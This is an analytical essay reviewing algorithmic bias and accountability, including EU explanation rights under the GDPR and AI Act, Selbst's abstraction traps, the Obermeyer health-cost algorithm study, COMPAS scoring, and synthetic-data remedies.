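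European law gives people some right to an explanation, though its extent was unclear for years. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mentions an explanation of automated decisions only in its preamble, but Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice has since read these rules broadly. In the SCHUFA case (2023), it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), about a customer refused a mobile phone contract, it held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be. The second kind of output in the loan example is close to this kind of explanation.

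The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to explanation in Article 86 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on the output of one of these systems can ask for the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited effect because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already has an equivalent. The right does have the advantage of applying even when a human makes the final decision.

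Article 86 seems to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. But an amending regulation that the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026 postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so applicants probably cannot rely on Article 86 before then. Systems already on the market by that date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that keeps its old model might therefore avoid the duty for a long time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

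The rules on training data are further along. Developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, must publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models on the market before the duty began. The summary should help people who want to know whether a developer used their work, but it will do little to help someone understand a particular output.

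### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021) question whether doctors need transparency to believe a medical algorithm's results. They argue that a doctor can be justified in accepting a diagnosis because the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can follow its steps. The evidence for reliability comes from testing, the algorithm's past record and expert knowledge. Doctors already accept this sort of evidence for drugs such as aspirin, which they prescribed for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

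Four critics replied that they found some of these arguments compelling but still saw reasons for concern. A doctor may be justified in believing that a patient has cancer without being justified in giving chemotherapy, which also requires moral considerations. The critics acknowledge that Durán and Jongsma had already made this distinction, but add that justifying a belief and justifying an action are not always easy to separate in medicine. Durán later came close to this view in his work with Pozzi on the melanoma case.

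Durán and Jongsma seem right that transparency is not necessary for justified belief. But reliability is harder to establish than their argument might suggest, because it is specific to a system's version and setting, as the case of Epic's sepsis model showed. If a system changes as often as Google's search algorithm, each revision may make part of its track record outdated.

Explanations can also reveal when a system with a good record is likely to fail. In Babushkina's example, a program recognised wolves by the snow in the photographs. A tool that highlighted the parts of each photograph the program relied on would have revealed this. Testing the program on photographs of dogs in snow would have revealed it too, but only someone who already suspected the problem would have thought to run that test.

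## Flawed data, wrong targets and misplaced use

The program that recognised wolves by snow had presumably learned from photographs in which most wolves stood in snow, the kind of fault that "garbage in, garbage out" describes. According to Tsamados and colleagues, evidence can also be misguided because developers left the social setting out of the design, or because someone used a sound algorithm in the wrong context.

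Tsamados et al. attribute the design faults to how developers think. Developers focus mostly on whether a program performs its task, and the review borrows the term "algorithmic formalism" for their attachment to prescribed rules and form. This habit is useful for analysing a process but tends to ignore social complexity. As a result, a tool intended to be neutral may entrench existing conditions while appearing precise.

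### Five ways to leave out the social setting

For a fuller diagnosis, the review turns to Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Abstraction here means treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. They describe five "traps":

- The framing trap is modelling only part of the system. A bail tool may come with a guarantee that its recommendations differ little between racial groups, but the guarantee can fail if judges follow the tool for some defendants and overrule it for others.
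- The portability trap is reusing a tool where it does not fit. Light bulbs and generators developed in France failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or pay for electricity.
- The formalism trap is replacing a social idea with a formula. An American guideline treats it as a warning sign if an employer selects one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate of another. In law this is only a first step, after which the employer can argue that the selection test is necessary for the job. Software that checks only the percentage leaves out the rest.
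- The ripple effect trap is ignoring how a tool changes the people around it. Judges who see a risk score before sentencing may come to care more about locking up dangerous people and less about rehabilitation.
- The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must involve technology. Courts use software to predict who will miss a hearing. If defendants miss hearings mainly because they are poor, help with travel might do more.

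Researchers have proposed many mathematical definitions of fairness, some of which conflict, and Selbst and colleagues argue that one can choose between them only by considering the social setting.

Their paper criticises research on "fair" algorithms, while the review applies the traps to the design of algorithms in general. That seems reasonable, but not all the traps are faults in evidence. The framing and portability traps can make an output unreliable, whereas a court in the solutionism trap might have excellent predictions and still spend its money badly. The traps also come from examples and older studies of technology, so they work better as a checklist than as a measure of how often things go wrong.

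### Bias against which standard

The review takes its neutral definition of bias from Danks and London's *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017). They point out that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Calling an algorithm biased is therefore not very informative unless the standard is named. For example, women made up 7.8 per cent of American aerospace engineers, which is a statistical bias relative to the population. Whether it is also a moral bias depends on what caused it and on what a fair distribution of jobs would be.

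Danks and London list five sources of bias:

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Training data | A self-driving car meant for the whole United States learns only from Pittsburgh and picks up local customs |
| Focus | A model uses information that the law forbids, or ignores information that would improve its predictions |
| Processing | A developer chooses a statistically biased method because it copes better with small samples |
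| Transfer to a new context | A car that learned to drive in the United States goes on the road in Britain |
| Interpretation | A user takes the output to mean something it does not |

Someone might make the last of these errors by reading a COMPAS score of 8 as an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. The scores run from 1 to 10 and, according to the developer's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), only rank a person against a comparison group. A person who scores 4 looks riskier than 30 per cent of that group. Each agency chooses the group, so the same answers could produce a different score at another agency.

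The review repeats Danks and London's hypothetical example of transfer, in which a health-care algorithm is moved from a research hospital to a rural clinic. The clinic's patients probably differ from the hospital's, so the predictions become less accurate. If the algorithm was also designed around the hospital's staff and equipment, it will allocate care badly at the clinic even where its predictions are right. These problems can arise even when nothing is wrong with the original data or design.

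Danks and London acknowledge that transfer bias is hard to distinguish from training data bias, because the difference depends on the algorithm's intended use. If the vendor built the algorithm for rural clinics, it trained it on data from the wrong patients. If a rural clinic adopted a tool meant for research hospitals, the clinic misused it. The errors would be the same, but the vendor would have to correct them in the first case and the clinic in the second.

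### Predicting cost instead of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a less obvious fault in a commercial product that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

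The algorithm used one year of insurance claims to predict a patient's medical costs for the next year, and the hospital treated predicted cost as a measure of need. Sicker patients cost more on average, but cost also depends on whether people get care. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, difficulty with transport or childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore tend to score a Black patient below an equally sick White patient.

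Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random from among those with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent.

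The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the target. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
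| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients but missed some expensive patients. The share is still well below the simulation's 46.5 per cent, partly because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationally. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the difference fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. The new target was experimental, and in 2019 they had yet to turn it into a product.

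The fault was that the model predicted the wrong thing, cost, so cleaner or more varied data would not have fixed it. Nothing suggests that the bills were wrong, and the hospital's records already included thousands of Black patients. The cost predictions were about equally good for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. More records of the same kind would have improved the cost predictions without correcting the target.

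Even if the target counts as part of the training data, and Obermeyer and colleagues do describe the remedy as changing the data, somebody first has to decide what the hospital means by need. Checking the records for errors would not prompt that decision. In *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems*, a UNICEF web page, Nolan draws a better prompt from the framing trap by asking whether the outcome variable is a proxy for the outcome people actually want.

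The review makes little use of this. It mentions the study in its introduction and later cites it for the claim that facial recognition lacks diverse datasets, a subject the study covers in one passing sentence. It does not mention the study when explaining misguided evidence, although that section would have benefited from an example with accurate data but the wrong target.

### Whether COMPAS counts a defendant's friends

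Tsamados et al. (2021) cite a warning from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018) about a vicious circle in COMPAS, which uses the criminal history of a defendant's friends as one of its criteria for predicting reoffending. A defendant with convicted friends would seem riskier and go to prison, which would increase the number of people with criminal records in that group of friends and make the others seem riskier too.

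The questionnaire does ask about friends. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* describes a "criminal associates" scale, which covers friends' drug use, offences, gang membership and arrests. But COMPAS has both risk scales, which predict reoffending, and needs scales, which help officers plan supervision and treatment. The friends scale is a needs scale, so the review's argument depends on whether it is also used to calculate a risk score.

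The guide's formula for violent reoffending uses age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of non-compliance, and problems with education and work. It does not use information about friends.

The sources conflict on reoffending in general. The guide itself names criminal associates as a primary factor, along with criminal history, drug involvement and juvenile delinquency. The *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016), which tested the tool on participants in mental health courts, lists the same four factors in the same order, so it may be following the guide.

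The developer, Northpointe, later gave a different account. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, issued under its new trading name, equivant, it said that most of the 137 questionnaire items are needs factors and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only", which it did not name. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) say the general score uses three scales (criminal involvement, substance abuse, and education and work) and two age variables. Their list does not include friends. It fits what the company told the reporters of ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, that its formula includes education and employment. However, Rudin and her co-authors relied on the company's own documentation, and they list five inputs while the company counts six.

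Friends' records probably do not enter the general risk score, at least in recent versions. Nobody outside the company can be sure because the formula is secret, so the review should not have stated as fact that these records are used.

Part of the paper's argument still holds, because a judge may see the friends scale even if the risk score ignores it. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) describes adding COMPAS results to the reports that judges read before sentencing, with the aim of addressing defendants' needs as well as their risk. In a New York study by DCJS, the state's criminal justice agency, the friends scale had the third-strongest correlation with rearrest of 19 COMPAS scales. Since the scale seems to work as a predictor, the objection to using it is that people should not be punished for the company they keep.

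Sentencing comes after conviction, so a prison sentence does not by itself give anyone a new criminal record. The circle would work only if harsher treatment also made people more likely to offend or be arrested again. Critics of predictive systems have argued that high bail has this effect.

A defendant's own record offers a more plausible route. According to Northpointe's *FAQ Document*, the company built the general scale to predict any arrest within two years, so arrest is a proxy for offending, much as cost was a proxy for need. Where police patrol more heavily, they will arrest more people for the same behaviour. Those arrests lengthen the records used to calculate the score, and when the police arrest the same people again, the score looks accurate. This feedback loop does not depend on the questions about friends.

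### How far the remedies go

Developers often leave protected variables such as race and gender out of a model, partly because the law restricts their use. The health-care algorithm excluded race but was still biased because of its target. A model's inputs can also introduce bias when they correlate with a protected variable. If 90 per cent of the people in one postcode belong to an ethnic minority and defaults have been common there, a bank's model that uses postcodes can raise the risk scores of nearly all those minority residents without any data on ethnicity. Dropping the postcode may not help if people's schools or employers also indicate their ethnicity.

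Leaving a variable out can also cause harm. Women reoffend less often than men, so a model that omits gender will tend to overestimate women's risk. And an auditor who does not know people's race cannot easily find a racial gap. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the gap in their study because the hospital had recorded patients' self-reported race. The review discusses a sensible compromise, in which an outside body holds the sensitive data and uses it to check for discrimination.

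Danks and London say that a developer can offset one bias with another only if they know the nature of the first, a condition the review leaves out. A hospital that wanted to keep predicting cost could add the missing amount to each Black patient's prediction. That amount is $1,801 if the hospital compares patients with the same number of illnesses, but $1,144 if it compares patients with the same specific illnesses. The hospital would also have to include race in the model. Changing the prediction target avoids having to choose an amount or include race. The statistically biased methods that Danks and London recommend for small or noisy samples would not help here, because the gap in costs is systematic.

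Piloting an algorithm in several settings should reveal a problem like the rural clinic's if the pilot measures the right thing. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health algorithms, including the one in the Obermeyer study, by how well they predicted cost. Repeating that kind of evaluation in every hospital in the country could still fail to reveal the gap in health. Pilot results also go out of date. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, about a jail in New Mexico, argues for continual revalidation because institutions and their populations change.

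Publishing the model with its data and their provenance, for instance in a datasheet, would at least have settled the question about friends. It might also have prevented other mistakes. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica made a wrong assumption about how COMPAS uses age, and so wrongly concluded that being African American raised a defendant's score even after accounting for criminal history. The researchers' own reconstruction of the formula also depends on assumptions they cannot verify.

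Still, publication only helps if someone has the data to check for bias. The health-care industry's use of cost was already known. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they could compare the algorithm's scores with patients' race and later health. A hospital cannot simply publish such private information, so the researchers released a synthetic dataset of artificial records that imitate the real ones.

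Synthetic data is also the review's most novel remedy for bias, but the released dataset shows its main weakness. Other researchers can rerun the analysis on the artificial records only because those records reproduce the patterns in the originals, so a model trained on them to predict cost would presumably learn the same bias.

The review is referring to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial examples and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. The first is trained to fool the second, so it learns to produce examples that resemble the training set. If 500 of 10,000 training photographs show people with dark skin, an ordinary generator will produce dark-skinned faces about 5 per cent of the time, or less if it fails to learn rare cases.

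The review praises StyleGAN2, a face generator, for creating diverse datasets. Its developers trained it on portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so people who seldom appear there are likely to be rare in its output too. A developer can correct the proportions by generating more of the rare faces, which may well help a facial recognition system that would otherwise see too few of them. But suppose only 500 of a generator's 10,000 training photographs show dark-skinned faces. The generator can vary the pose and lighting using what it learned from the other 9,500, but everything it has learned about dark-skinned faces in particular still comes from those 500. To find out whether the artificial faces had helped, a developer would need to test the recognition system on real photographs of people from the underrepresented group.
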